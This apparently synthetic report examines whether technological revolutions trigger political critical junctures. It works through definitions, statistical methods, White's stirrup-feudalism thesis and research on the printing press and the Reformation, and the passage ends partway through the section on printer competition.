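# Technological revolutions as triggers of political critical junctures

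## Critical junctures and how a technology could trigger one

A critical juncture is a relatively short period when people can remake political institutions that are normally hard to change, and when their choice has lasting effects. Political scientists use the idea to explain why countries end up with different party systems, constitutions or states. In *Critical Junctures*, a handbook chapter on the history of the concept, Capoccia credits Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan with first using it in comparative history. In 1967 they traced the party systems of Western Europe back to three "crucial junctures" much earlier in each nation's past. In 1991 Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier studied how Latin American countries first brought organized labour into politics, and how the different methods affected their later regimes.

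Researchers usually trace critical junctures to a long-running social conflict, such as that between church and state, or to a sudden shock, such as the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s. New technologies are a less familiar explanation. The printing press, gunpowder, the railway, the factory, radio and nuclear fission all came before or alongside large political changes, and for each of them someone has argued that the technology made those changes possible. The question now is whether artificial intelligence could do the same. It is most pressing for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Answering it requires a fairly strict definition of a critical juncture, because almost any upheaval looks like one if the details are ignored.

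### The parts of a critical juncture

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period must be short relative to the process it starts, so a decade may qualify if the outcome appears a century later but cannot if it appears the next year. The probability must be high relative to the periods before and after. In ordinary times, economic, cultural and organizational constraints leave powerful people few feasible options, and during a juncture those constraints relax.

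An invented example shows how a technology could trigger a critical juncture. In a market town on a wide river, one family has run the ferry for generations under a royal charter. In the 1710s the town gains a bridge. By 1720 most carts use it, and in 1723 a court rules that the family's charter covers only boats. Nobody now has a settled right to charge for crossing the bridge, and the town must decide who governs the tolls. The ferry family and a group of merchants each want control, while some councillors propose an elected toll board. The council is short of money. The merchants offer to pay its debts, and in 1725 their plan beats the elected board by one vote.

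The antecedent conditions are whatever set this town apart before the critical juncture, including a rich and organized body of merchants. A second town downstream also has a bridge and is subject to the same court ruling, but one landowner there holds most of the property and takes the tolls with little resistance.

Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, draws a further distinction between permissive and productive conditions, which historians often conflate. Permissive conditions loosen constraints, as the collapse of the ferry monopoly does in the example. Productive conditions operate once constraints have loosened and produce the differences between cases. In one town these are the council's debts and the merchants' offer, and in the other the landowner's control. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* makes a similar distinction for single events, which may allow an outcome,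 bring it about, or do both. The distinction matters a great deal for technology because a bridge can end a monopoly without determining who takes over, and the two towns have the same bridge but different toll regimes. Technological determinism, the view that a technology by itself determines the political outcome, in effect treats a permissive condition as a productive one.

The vote then leaves a legacy. The merchants form a company, hire collectors and borrow against future tolls. Twenty years on, a council that wanted the tolls back would have to repay the lenders and dismiss the collectors. This is path dependence, in which an early choice makes later departures from it harder. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, treat a legacy as a requirement: "no legacy, no critical juncture". But an institution may also last because something outside it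 continually sustains it, which they call a constant cause and treat as a rival explanation. If the company keeps the tolls only because its members remain the richest people in town, the vote of 1725 explains little. The case for a legacy is much stronger if the company still collects tolls after the merchants go bankrupt.

### Where the theorists disagree

Economists who study path dependence often attribute its first step to an accumulation of small accidents. W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers drift towards one side of the road because of chance encounters, stray dogs and the placement of traffic lights. Capoccia and Kelemen object that this leaves out power. They point out that an official rule imposed driving on the right in Paris in 1794, and that Napoleon's conquests spread the practice across much of the continent. They advise looking for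 the few people whose decisions counted and asking what else those people could have done.

Other scholars put more weight on antecedent conditions. Capoccia cites Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for whom a juncture is a major event that upsets the balance of power and magnifies small existing differences between nations. On that view, one could have predicted the fate of both bridge towns from their property registers. Capoccia replies that background conditions often exist for decades without effect. He cites Thomas Ertman's work on Britain, where popular and elite demand for parliamentary reform dated back to the mid-eighteenth century, but the Reform Act came only in 1832, after a series of decisions by a few politicians. He reports that Soifer stays agnostic about how much structure and choice each contribute. That seems the right starting point for technologies too, because the balance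 could easily differ between cases.

Scholars also disagree about whether a critical juncture has to produce change. Collier and Munck require a major episode of institutional innovation, while Capoccia and Kelemen also count a "near miss", in which change was possible but did not happen. They would still call 1723 to 1725 a critical juncture if the council had considered an elected board and then handed the tolls back to the ferry family. They argue that a researcher who collects only the places where institutions changed cannot tell what caused the change. Including cases without change is good practice for studying technology under either definition, because places that received a new technology and kept their old institutions are some of the best evidence available.

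The most serious objection to applying the concept to technology is that many technologies spread slowly and cumulatively. Capoccia and Kelemen exclude tipping points because, when pressure builds for decades until the old order gives way at some threshold, the outcome grows more likely throughout, and no brief period stands out in which a decision was especially likely to matter. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, report a broader criticism from scholars of incremental change, who hold that the whole approach relies too much on outside shocks and neglects gradual change. A slow technology can still trigger a critical juncture if its effects reach institutions through a definite break, as the bridge's did through the court ruling, but researchers have to identify that break and show that the outcome was open when it came.

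Capoccia and Kelemen also sketch a way to compare how critical two periods were. It has two ingredients. If P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture and P₁ the probability after it, the size of the jump is

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁).

If T₀ is the length of the juncture and T₁ the time from its end to the outcome, the leverage over time is

ln(T₁ / T₀).

The score rises with both the jump and the leverage. Decisions that lift an outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6 give a jump of about 0.33, while a last-minute decision that lifts it from 0.9 to 0.95 gives about 0.05. For the bridge town, two years of dispute followed by sixty years of company rule gives a leverage of ln 30, or about 3.4. A forty-year upheaval whose outcome appears only thirty years after it ends would have negative leverage. Nobody knows these probabilities for real history, and Capoccia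 and Kelemen do not ask historians to calculate scores. They offer the formula to make explicit what rival historians already argue about.

They also caution that a juncture is critical only in relation to a particular institution. The bridge reopened the question of tolls but may have left the parish, the courts and the council's election rules unchanged. A claim that printing or radio "transformed politics" is therefore too vague to test until we know which institution it refers to.

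### What counts as a technological revolution

The economist Carlota Perez, who argues that technological revolutions come in cycles, defines one as a cluster of new technologies, products and industries able to cause "an upheaval in the whole fabric of the economy". She counts five since about 1770, from the Industrial Revolution to the age of information and telecommunications. Her definition suits steam and steel but fits less well with technologies that mainly affected war or communication, so a broader one is more useful here: a cluster of new technologies that changes production, communication or war across a whole society. Some cases remain borderline, such as the stirrup, which is a single device and may not have changed very much, though historians dispute this.

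A technological revolution is at most a trigger, the event or change that opens a critical juncture, and is separate from the juncture itself. Collier and Munck warn against confusing a shock with the period of institutional innovation that follows it. They speak of a "post-9/11" juncture in American law, where others would call the attack itself the juncture. They also note that large shocks do not always open a juncture. On the Colliers' account, for example, the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the labour politics they studied in Latin America.

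### Rulers choose what to adopt

Political scientists have written surprisingly little about this. Lindvall (2017), in *Technology and Politics*, searched more than a century of the *American Political Science Review*, the discipline's leading journal, and found three articles with "technology" or a variant of it in the title. His main contribution is to distinguish generic technologies, which are the tools, techniques and knowledge that people use in any productive activity, from political uses, which are the instruments and resources that states build out of them. For example, the typewriter is a generic technology, while a ministry's filing system, with its typewriters, standardized paper and trained clerks, is a political use.

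The distinction matters because of endogeneity, which arises when a supposed cause is partly a product of the thing it is supposed to explain. If countries with more telegraph offices have more centralized governments, the telegraph may have made central control possible, or governments already bent on central control may have paid for the offices. A researcher can't tell which from the correlation alone. Lindvall argues that political uses of technology are always endogenous, but that a researcher can "at times" treat a generic technology as coming from outside politics, particularly one first developed for narrowly economic purposes.

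He calls adoption "a fundamentally political choice". A ruling party that expects a technology to help its opponents in the long run has good reason to keep it out, even if it is efficient. Early adopters were therefore not a random sample, and a simple comparison with late adopters partly measures what their rulers already wanted. Military technology is especially prone to this problem because rulers so often commission it themselves. The bridge is a milder case. If merchants built it for trade, we can infer little from its arrival about who would win the tolls. But if the council built it to break the ferry family's power, the struggle over the crossing had started before construction began.

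### Three ways a technology can open a window

Institutions survive partly because the people who want to overturn them lack the means. A technology can give them the means by changing who can fight. A new weapon may favour a small trained elite or a mass of conscripts, and it may be so expensive that only those with a large treasury can afford it. Groups that previously had no military importance can then bargain for rights, while those whose walls no longer protect them can lose the rights they had.

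A technology can also change who is able to communicate and organize, among both subjects and rulers. Dissenters may find each other across long distances, and ministries may instruct their agents in remote provinces. Lindvall observes that comparative research has concentrated on communication among the governed and mostly overlooked the machinery of government, so the published evidence probably overrepresents mobilization.

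Finally, a technology can trigger a critical juncture by changing who holds wealth and how much power workers have. New industries enrich people whom existing institutions shut out, and they may bring together workers whose strikes can stop production. The bridge, for example, created income that the old charter did not assign to anyone.

A single technology can act through several of these routes at once. All three are permissive conditions, and none indicates which institutions will follow.

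### Four tests

None of the works discussed above includes a checklist for deciding whether a technology triggered a critical juncture. This report applies the four tests below to historical cases from the stirrup to nuclear fission. The tests are provisional and rest only on the reasons given for each.

1. The technology was in wide use before the window opened.
2. No other shock explains the opening as well.
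3. Places with more of the technology changed more.
4. Real alternatives existed, and the one chosen lasted.

The timing test is the crudest and the hardest to dispute. An invention that almost nobody used at the time cannot have shifted the balance of power, however important it later became. A partial exception is a weapon that changes every government's calculations after a single demonstration. In that case, "wide use" has to mean wide knowledge of what the weapon can do.

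Many attractive explanations weaken when we look for other shocks. Wars, plagues, famines and bankruptcies were common in every century when a major technology spread, and any of them can loosen constraints. If the bridge town's council had gone bankrupt in 1723 after a flood, the flood might explain the new toll regime just as well as the bridge does.

Comparing places helps avoid mistaking a general trend for the effect of one technology. This comparison is sometimes impossible because the technology reached every relevant country within a few years or only one country had it. The claim then rests on the remaining tests and deserves less confidence.

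The requirement of real alternatives comes from Capoccia and Kelemen, who want counterfactuals to stay close to the historical record by using options that were available at the time, that the people in charge considered, and that lost narrowly. The elected toll board, which lost by one vote, is an ideal example, while a proposal that no one made until a century later would not qualify. A technology that passes every test except this last one may have changed politics profoundly, but not through a critical juncture.

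### Four dates and the lag between them

Arguments about how quickly politics responds to technology often go astray because people start the clock at different points. Four dates need keeping apart.

| Date | Meaning | The bridge town |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Someone first makes the technology work | 1700, when builders elsewhere first span a river this wide |
| Wide use | Enough people use it to alter the balance of power | 1720, when most carts cross by the bridge |
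| Opening of the window | The usual constraints on change loosen | 1723, when the court ends the ferry monopoly |
| Settlement | The main contenders stop trying to overturn the new institutions | 1725, when the ferry family drops its last petition |

The lag is the time from wide use to settlement, which here is five years. Counting from invention would make it twenty-five years, but most of that time was spent raising money for a bridge. The window was open for only two years.

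Dating either end of the lag requires judgement. Historians can move the date of wide use by decades depending on the threshold they choose, which makes comparisons of lags across centuries imprecise. The settlement is even harder to date, because contenders who have stopped fighting may start again. Collier and Munck describe legacies that emerge through "reactive sequences", in which a move to the left provokes a move to the right and then a partial return, and an observer partway through can easily mistake one step for the end. They report an unresolved dispute over whether enough time has passed to judge the Latin American market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. The same difficulty applies to recent technologies.

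### Two statistical methods

Because people choose whether to adopt a technology, comparing places with more and less of it cannot by itself isolate the technology's effect. Researchers commonly address this problem in two ways, each of which depends on an assumption they cannot fully test with the data.

An instrumental variable is a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Suppose a researcher studying a hundred river towns wants to know whether having a bridge makes a town more likely to elect its toll board. Bridges are cheaper to build on rock than on mud, and politics does not determine what the riverbed is made of. Suppose 80 per cent of the towns on rock have bridges, against 30 per cent of those on mud, and 45 per cent of the towns on rock have elected toll boards, against 20 per cent of those on mud. If the riverbed affects elections only through bridges,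 the researcher can divide the 25-point gap in elected boards by the 50-point gap in bridges. The result is that a bridge raised the chance of an elected board by about 50 percentage points in towns where having a bridge depended on the riverbed. The method fails if the instrument affects the outcome in some other way. For example, rocky towns may have quarries, and quarries may support a guild of masons who would have demanded elections with or without a bridge.

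Difference-in-differences compares how places that received a technology changed with how places without it changed over the same period. If the share of towns with elected boards rose from 10 to 40 per cent where bridges were built, and from 20 to 30 per cent where none were, the researcher subtracts the second group's gain of 10 percentage points from the first group's 30 and attributes the remaining 20 to the bridges. Comparing changes removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups and of any trend they share. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the bridges. That assumption fails if the crown built first in towns where a reform movement was already growing, because the researcher would then attribute the reformers' effect to the bridges. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the technology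 arrived. Similar earlier trends support the assumption, but they cannot rule out some other change that affected the bridge towns in the same year as the bridges.

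## The stirrup and feudalism

In 1962 the American historian Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup, the loop that supports a rider's foot, led to feudalism in western Europe. Specialists have since rejected most of his argument. It is still a useful first case because White built it as a chain of separate steps, and critics have attacked nearly every one.

Historians of White's day used "feudalism" to mean a system of relations between lords and warriors. As Hemming explains in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, a lord granted land, called a fief, to a warrior, who became his vassal. In return, the vassal swore personal loyalty to the lord and owed him military service. Lords generally expected a vassal to equip himself to fight on horseback. The system existed in societies with weak central government.

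### Brunner's argument and White's repair

In 1887, long before White, the legal historian Heinrich Brunner proposed that feudalism was a side effect of mounted shock combat among the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and Germany (Gans 2002, *The Great Stirrup Controversy*). In shock combat, riders charge into the enemy rather than throwing spears or shooting from a distance. Brunner believed that Charles Martel, the Frankish ruler, conceived the new system at or just after the battle of Poitiers in 732, where he drove off Muslim raiders from Spain.

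White noticed that Martel had begun confiscating church land for a new class of mounted warriors before the battle, as Roland (2009) explains in *War and Technology*, so the battle cannot have given Martel the idea. White also doubted that the Muslim threat was serious enough to make Martel risk the church's support, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Student Book Review* (2016). But he kept the rest of Brunner's account, which left him with "an extraordinary drama which lacks motivation", in a passage that Sloan (1994) quotes in *The Stirrup Controversy*. White looked for the missing motive in archaeology and decided it was the stirrup.

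His argument has five steps:

1. Stirrups reached the Franks by the 730s, and Martel saw their military value before his contemporaries did.
2. Stirrups let a rider brace himself and strike with a lance much harder than before.
3. Cavalry therefore replaced infantry as the main arm of the Frankish army.
4. Warhorses and equipment were expensive, and mounted warriors needed land to support them.
5. Martel and his successors granted land in return for mounted service, and feudalism grew out of those grants.

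The second step, on the mechanics of fighting, is central to the argument. In White's account, which Tedium (2022) reprints, a rider without stirrups held his spear at the end of his arm and struck with the strength of his shoulder and biceps. With stirrups he could tuck the lance under his arm, a position historians call "couched", and strike with the weight of the moving horse. If all five steps were correct, the stirrup would have triggered a critical juncture by changing who could fight, and Martel's redistribution of church land would be the decision that had lasting effects.

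### Whether the Franks had stirrups in time

Stirrups certainly existed early enough to have contributed to the rise of feudalism. Hemming's annotated bibliography, *Sources & Suggestions for Further Research*, includes Albert Dien's work on two Chinese ceramic figurines with stirrups, from 302 and 322, and Florin Curta's finds of stirrups from central Europe in the first half of the seventh century. Curta's stirrups belonged to the Avars, a people from the steppe. A Byzantine military handbook from about 600 also mentions stirrups.

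Frankish use of stirrups is much harder to show. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Martel's armies made little use of them. The military historian Matthew Bennett, whom Hemming quotes, went further in 1995 and wrote that pictures show no stirrups in use in the West until at least the mid-ninth century.

This evidence is incomplete. KPU's *Medieval Technologies* notes that very few texts of the period mention stirrups, and that most early finds come from graves, so archaeologists know little about peoples who buried their dead without equipment. Frankish riders may have had more stirrups than have been found. But White's argument requires that stirrups were widely used by the 730s, or at least used enough for Martel to base his army on them, and missing evidence can't show that they were. The timing test White used against Brunner therefore counts against his own argument too.

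### Whether a lancer needed stirrups

Even with an early date, the argument would fail if riders could already fight this way without stirrups. In the 1980s Peter Connolly, a specialist on the Roman army, reconstructed a Roman cavalry saddle from archaeological finds. It had four horns that held the rider in place. Ann Hyland, a historian and professional horse trainer, tried one of his saddles on her own horse and found that she could use a thrusting spear effectively without stirrups. Hemming regards the point as proven. Penn, Russell and Wilson, in *On the Roman-Byzantine adoption of the stirrup once more*, report that most scholars now share Philip Rance's view that stirrups "probably made easier what was already possible".

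Written sources also describe armoured lancers without stirrups. Sloan mentions the *Aethiopica*, a late antique romance in which straps around the horse support the lance and the rider only has to guide it. A romance is doubtful evidence for how cavalry fought, but this one shows that its author could imagine an alternative to the stirrup.

Riders who had stirrups did not always couch their lances. Nithard, a grandson of Charlemagne, watched Frankish horsemen train near Verdun in 842, more than a century after Poitiers. Bachrach (1988), in *Caballus et Caballarius in Medieval Warfare*, points out that they brandished their spear shafts overhand and turned away before contact. This isn't conclusive, because men who were trying not to hurt each other may have fought differently in battle. The Bayeux Tapestry, made about 1080, is stronger evidence, since it shows some Norman riders with stirrups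 throwing their lances or stabbing overhand. If couching the lance was decisive, it is odd that trained cavalry used it only some of the time three centuries after Poitiers.

### How Carolingian armies fought

The most damaging challenge to White's third step came in 1970, when Bachrach and Donald Bullough separately examined the armies of the Carolingians, the dynasty named after Martel, and concluded that cavalry was not the decisive arm. *Warfare and Society in the Carolingian Ostmark* notes, in summarizing their case, that a cavalry charge was useless against a fortress or across a marsh, and that much Carolingian warfare took place in such settings.

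Bachrach's later article gives examples. In the Suntal mountains in 782, Frankish horsemen charged a line of Saxons on foot, each man riding as fast as he could, and the Saxons surrounded them and killed almost all of them. At the river Dyle in 891, King Arnulf faced a Viking camp behind a swamp. He ordered most of his men to dismount and attack on foot, and kept a mounted reserve in case of ambush. Poitiers itself is an awkward starting point for a cavalry revolution, because Martel's Franks won there fighting exclusively on foot, according to Gassmann (2018) in *Combat Training for Horse and Rider in the Early Middle Ages*.

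Gassmann rates cavalry more highly than Bachrach does and thinks it often decided field battles, but he also disputes the thesis. He argues that European armies had real cavalry continuously from late antiquity, and that Brunner's idea that it vanished with Rome and returned under the Carolingians is "no longer tenable". On either view, there was no sudden switch from infantry to cavalry around 730 for the stirrup to explain.

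### What a warhorse cost

The claim that cavalry depended on land has much stronger support. Bachrach calculates that a warhorse weighing about 1,300 pounds ate about 4,370 pounds of grain a year. Before the crusades, farmers harvested only about two grains for each one they sowed, so one horse consumed the surplus of about nine farm workers, and its hay and straw took the labour of another. Training was expensive too. The ninth-century scholar Rabanus Maurus quoted a proverb that a man could become a horseman in youth but hardly ever later.

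Gassmann thinks Bachrach overestimates the size of warhorses. He estimates from skeletons that a typical warhorse stood about 140 to 145 centimetres at the shoulder, and he cites trials in which horses of about 880 pounds performed well as late Roman heavy cavalry. If feed rises in proportion to weight, a horse of that size would need the surplus of about six workers instead of nine. That would still be a heavy burden for a society with little coin and poor harvests, so it makes sense that a ruler who wanted horsemen would compensate them with land.

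Horses cost the same to feed whether or not their riders used stirrups. The cost of cavalry may help explain why rulers granted land in return for military service, but it doesn't connect those grants to the stirrup.

### Stirrups and cavalry without feudalism

Many peoples adopted stirrups without moving towards feudalism, which counts against the claim that stirrups produced it. Sloan's main complaint is that White never dealt with armoured cavalry outside France, which existed without stirrups long before 700 and with them afterwards, but was not accompanied by feudalism in either period. The Byzantines kept a professional army. A Muslim governor in Khurasan, in the east of the caliphate, ordered his troops to adopt iron stirrups at the end of the seventh century. The Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups and still fought on foot at Hastings in 1066.

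These cases show that stirrups alone were not enough to produce feudalism, but they may still have mattered in combination with something else, most obviously weak government. An emperor who could collect taxes could pay his cavalry in money, while a Frankish king with little revenue had little to offer but land. If so, feudalism depended mostly on state capacity, an antecedent condition, and only slightly on the stirrup.

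The causation may also have run the other way. According to Sloan, Hans Delbrück, a German military historian who wrote around 1900, thought that Roman infantry depended on a discipline only some societies could produce. He thought Frankish warriors insisted on fighting as individual heroes, so they chose the equipment that made a single fighter most formidable. On this account, a society of lords and strongmen came first and adopted heavy cavalry because it suited them.

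Other historians in Sloan's survey give cavalry a minor role and attribute feudalism to the Viking and Magyar raids of the ninth century. Raiders struck quickly and left, a distant king could not respond in time, and power passed to local lords who could. I find this a more persuasive explanation than the stirrup for why power became local, but it starts more than a century after Martel, so it cannot explain his seizures of church land.

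### The charge of determinism

Peter Sawyer published the first strong attack on White in 1963, in an article with Rodney Hilton, who dealt with White's chapter on the plough. Sawyer accused White of "technical determinism". Unlike the objections about dates and battles, this one concerns the inferences between the steps, since showing that a step was possible does not show that it had to happen. Even if stirrups made the couched lance possible, the Franks could have ignored it, as the Anglo-Saxons ignored mounted combat at Hastings. If they did want heavy cavalry, they might have found another way to pay for it.

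White's book already contained an answer. He wrote that the stirrup made the new form of attack possible "although it did not demand" it. A new device, he said, opens a door, and people decide whether to go through. He also called the stirrup a catalyst. Roland takes this to mean that it had its effect only because of what was already in Frankish society, and that other societies would have reacted differently. In *Once More into the Stirrups* (2003), Roland argued that critics had largely misread White and overlooked his careful qualifications. Roland also made some allowance for White's style, since the stirrup chapter began as a public lecture, and he thought White's skill as a writer in some ways worked against him.

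Sloan finds the same chapter's conclusion "unequivocal". In the chapter's last paragraph, White wrote that the needs of the new warfare "found expression in a new form of western European society". Roland seems right about what White said he believed, but the critics have a point about his narrative. In that narrative, Martel sees the stirrup, grasps what it can do and reorganizes his kingdom, and White never gives him a serious alternative. A reader could accept every qualification and still conclude that the stirrup had determined the outcome.

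Roland asks who made the new technology available, a question White neglected. Rulers often commission military inventions themselves, which is Lindvall's problem of endogeneity. The stirrup is an exception because it came from Asia and no Frankish ruler commissioned it, though the Franks still chose whether to adopt it.

### Whether the weaker claim can be tested

The claim that the stirrup opened the door to shock combat is more modest than determinism and close to what Soifer calls a permissive condition. It is still testable, because it implies that riders without stirrups could not fight this way. Connolly's saddle and the earlier armoured lancers suggest that they could, so the claim in its strict form probably fails.

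The catalyst version requires a different test, because a catalyst speeds up a process that might happen anyway. Researchers would have to compare regions with similarly weak rulers and similar bands of warriors, and see whether those that adopted stirrups earlier also began granting land for mounted service earlier. The data may never be good enough for this comparison, because few written sources mention stirrups and burial customs distort the archaeological finds.

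Hardly anyone disputes the remaining claim, that stirrups made mounted fighting somewhat easier, but it doesn't explain why the Franks reorganized landholding in the eighth century when other horsemen did not.

### Whether feudalism was one thing

The last step also depends on the concept of feudalism. Hemming notes that historians have contested this concept for decades, and that many no longer consider it valid. The standard description combines a personal bond between lord and warrior, a form of land tenure and a method of raising troops. These did not have to appear together or for the same reason.

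Writers disagree widely about when and where feudalism began. White dated it to the 730s, while those who stress the Viking raids date it to the ninth century. Hyun Jin Kim, in a 2013 book, traces many of the same structures to steppe peoples who moved west from the fifth century onwards. David Edge and John Paddock, historians of armour whom Sloan cites, credit King Canute's England with one of the most formidable "feudal" defence systems in Europe, although English armies still fought on foot in the eleventh century.

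Feudalism is too unclear an outcome to be traced to a clear cause. It covers at least three institutions that developed over several centuries, so a historian can find some part of it that began soon after almost any invention. Capoccia and Kelemen's advice to name the particular institution would have helped White a good deal. Evidence could refute the claim that Martel granted church land in return for mounted service because of the stirrup, and the evidence against it is now fairly strong.

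### Errors to look for in later cases

White's argument is still repeated even though it has been refuted. Hemming found a version close to the original in a 2021 edition of a respected undergraduate textbook, with "vassalage" in place of "feudalism". Neat explanations of this kind are common in the history of technology, and one purpose of the four tests is to catch the errors that make them look sound.

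Loose dating is the easiest error to miss, because an invention and a political change in the same century can seem simultaneous. White treated the stirrup's first appearance as a turning point, but the relevant date was when it came into wide use.

A second error is to settle on one cause too soon. White arrived at the stirrup by ruling out the Muslim threat and taking the best remaining explanation. This method works only if the list of candidates is complete, and Sloan observes that White mentions the Vikings only once, in a section on crop rotation. Military explanations, including later ones based on gunpowder, are prone to this error because wars usually bring debt, taxes and new alliances along with new weapons.

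White also rarely compared the Franks with other societies. When he came to cavalry that had flourished elsewhere without stirrups, he said the subject needed "much more careful investigation" and returned to the Franks.

Defining the outcome vaguely is the most damaging error, because it can hide the others. "Modernity", "democracy" and "the nation state" are all as loosely defined as "feudalism".

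## The printing press and the Reformation

The Reformation was the sixteenth-century revolt against the Catholic Church that created the Protestant churches. It began in Germany about two generations after the first European printing press, and people have credited the press with the revolt's success ever since. Martin Luther, the friar and professor who started the revolt, called printing God's highest gift of grace. The claim that the Reformation succeeded because of the press is easier to test than White's claim about feudalism because the outcome is more definite. Records show whether a particular city was Protestant in a particular year, and whether it had passed a law to reorganize its church and schools.

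### From Mainz to Westphalia

Johann Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450 and had a Bible on sale by 1455. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) reports that by 1500 printers had produced nearly eight million books and 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press. Book prices fell by about 85 per cent, partly because of better methods of making paper and ink.

In October 1517 Luther issued ninety-five theses against indulgences, the Church's promises to reduce the punishment for sins in return for donations. He taught at Wittenberg, a small town in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation of princes, bishops and self-governing cities under an elected emperor. The first princes officially turned Protestant around 1525, and cities began to make the new arrangements law through church ordinances.

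Emperor Charles V, a Catholic, defeated the Protestant princes in 1547, but Pettegree (2017) notes in *Print and the Reformation* that Charles could not force Catholic worship back on places that had already reformed. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own lands. It left out the Calvinists, followers of the French reformer John Calvin. The Thirty Years War broke out in 1618 and ended in 1648 with the Peace of Westphalia, which gave Calvinists legal recognition.

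### How print weakened the Church's monopoly

Luther's complaints were not new. *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016) lists several earlier movements that attacked the Church's wealth. The Church and its allies suppressed them, and the best-known leader, the Prague preacher Jan Hus, was burned at the stake in 1415. His followers survived in Bohemia, so a reform movement could hold one kingdom without print, but none of these spread across the Empire.

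Printers had no particular wish to help reformers. Pettegree describes an industry short of customers, in which most of the first printers went bankrupt after producing too many copies of the same few books. Their best client was the Church, which ordered sermons, prayer books and indulgence certificates. The certificates were single sheets that a printer could produce by the thousand and sell to one buyer for cash.

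Luther gave printers works that sold better. Many were in German, and about half of those from the first three years ran to fewer than eight pages. With a single copy, a printer in another city could reset the text and have it on sale in two days. By April 1521 printers had published 615 editions of his works. The imperial assembly at Worms banned them that year, but the ban had little effect. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, cites an estimate of ten million pamphlet copies between 1518 and 1530. People who couldn't read could hear a pamphlet read aloud or look at printed caricatures of the pope.

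The career of Melchior Lotter, a Leipzig printer, shows how little printers' own loyalties affected what they printed. Lotter published the confessors' manual for the indulgence campaign that offended Luther, and in 1518 he published the first Catholic attack on him. The next year he sent his son to Wittenberg with a set of good type to print Luther's books.

### Rubin's test

Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600, after adjusting for differences such as city size and the presence of a bishop. He adjusted for these because printers favoured large cities and bishops' seats, and bishops resisted reform. Before the adjustments, cities with presses converted slightly less often across his whole sample. He found no clear effect for 1530, even though pamphlets should have mattered most at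 the start.

Rubin suspected that differences in literacy were obscuring the effect of printing. Places with many literate churchmen may have attracted printers and also stayed loyal to Rome. There are no good figures for literacy before printing, so he used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, like the riverbed in the bridge towns example. Gutenberg's assistants and partners kept the method of casting type secret, so presses tended to spread outwards from Mainz.

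With this method the estimates rise to 52.1 points for 1530, 43.6 for 1560 and 28.7 for 1600. The published article, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600.

The much larger figures in Rubin's working papers mostly cover different dates or sets of cities. The 52.1-point figure is for 1530, and the same paper's figure for 1600 is almost identical to the published one. An earlier draft, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2011), gives 57.4 points by 1600, but only for cities within ten miles of a press and inside the Empire. In another draft, Rubin estimated a smaller effect of 19 points by 1560, again within the Empire.

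The result for 1600 is less secure than the published figure suggests. When Rubin tried a different estimator in the 2012 version, the effects became statistically weaker, and the one for 1600 turned negative, though indistinguishable from zero. Another concern is that the instrument gives an effect for 1560 more than four times as large as the ordinary comparison does. Rubin's explanation about churchmen may account for that gap, or distance from Mainz may reflect something besides presses.

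### Whether distance from Mainz is a good instrument

Zhao argues that distance often looks important when it isn't. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so distance from almost any point will correlate with almost anything that varies by region. She took an existing model that uses distance from Wittenberg to predict which cities became Protestant, and replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places. Distance from 24 of them was statistically significant. Being closer to Rome, the seat of the pope, appeared to make a city more likely to turn Protestant, and this apparent effect was more than three times as strong as Wittenberg's.

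She also ran simulations in which distance from one point determined the outcome, but the researcher mistakenly measured distance from another. Distance from the wrong point was statistically significant about 94 per cent of the time. The simulations overstate the risk for real studies, because the simulated outcome contained no random variation and each trial had a thousand observations. Most of her tests also concern Wittenberg rather than Mainz. On Mainz, she points out that more than 120 cities had presses by 1480, so distance should no longer have kept cities from adopting printing by 1500.

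Rubin anticipated part of this problem. He controlled for region and for distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, the other main centre of reform, and he checked that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops or were self-governing. These steps make his result more credible, but they cannot prove that distance from Mainz affected the Reformation only through presses. It seems reasonable to accept that presses helped the Reformation spread but to treat the exact percentages as doubtful.

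Zhao also found that Luther's ideas spread very fast. When printers in several cities published the same pamphlet, editions more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg appeared, on average, only about a month later than editions printed closer to it. This weakens the case that having a local press was decisive, but not the case for the importance of printing as a whole, because comparing cities cannot reveal an effect that reached all of them.

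### Printers' rivals and printers' deaths

A city's only printer could turn down a dangerous pamphlet at little cost, while a printer with competitors would lose the sale to one of them. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, tested whether competition mattered, using data on printing in European cities from 1454 to 1600. They found that it predicted what printers published, and that Protestant publishing was associated with changes in city institutions.

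*Media, markets and institutional change* (2015), an earlier version of this research, looks at how many printing firms each city had in 1517, when Luther's arguments first circulated. Cities with more firms produced more Protestant works and were more likely to pass Reformation laws. Competition among printers mattered most where city governments had the least legal autonomy from feudal lords, so it may have partly made up for a lack of political freedom.

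Rebellious cities might have attracted more printers, so the researchers used printers' deaths as a source of competition unrelated to local opinion. *New Media and Market Structure*, a preliminary draft by Dittmar and Seabold (2017), reports that about 40 per cent of printing cities had a single firm, and that firms elsewhere often agreed not to compete. When a master printer died, such agreements tended to collapse and new firms moved in. In *New media, competition and growth*, which covers more than 7,000 firms, Dittmar found that a firm's output fell sharply after its owner died, so any extra books had to come from rivals and newcomers. Cities where printers had died shortly before 1517 went on to produce more Protestant works.

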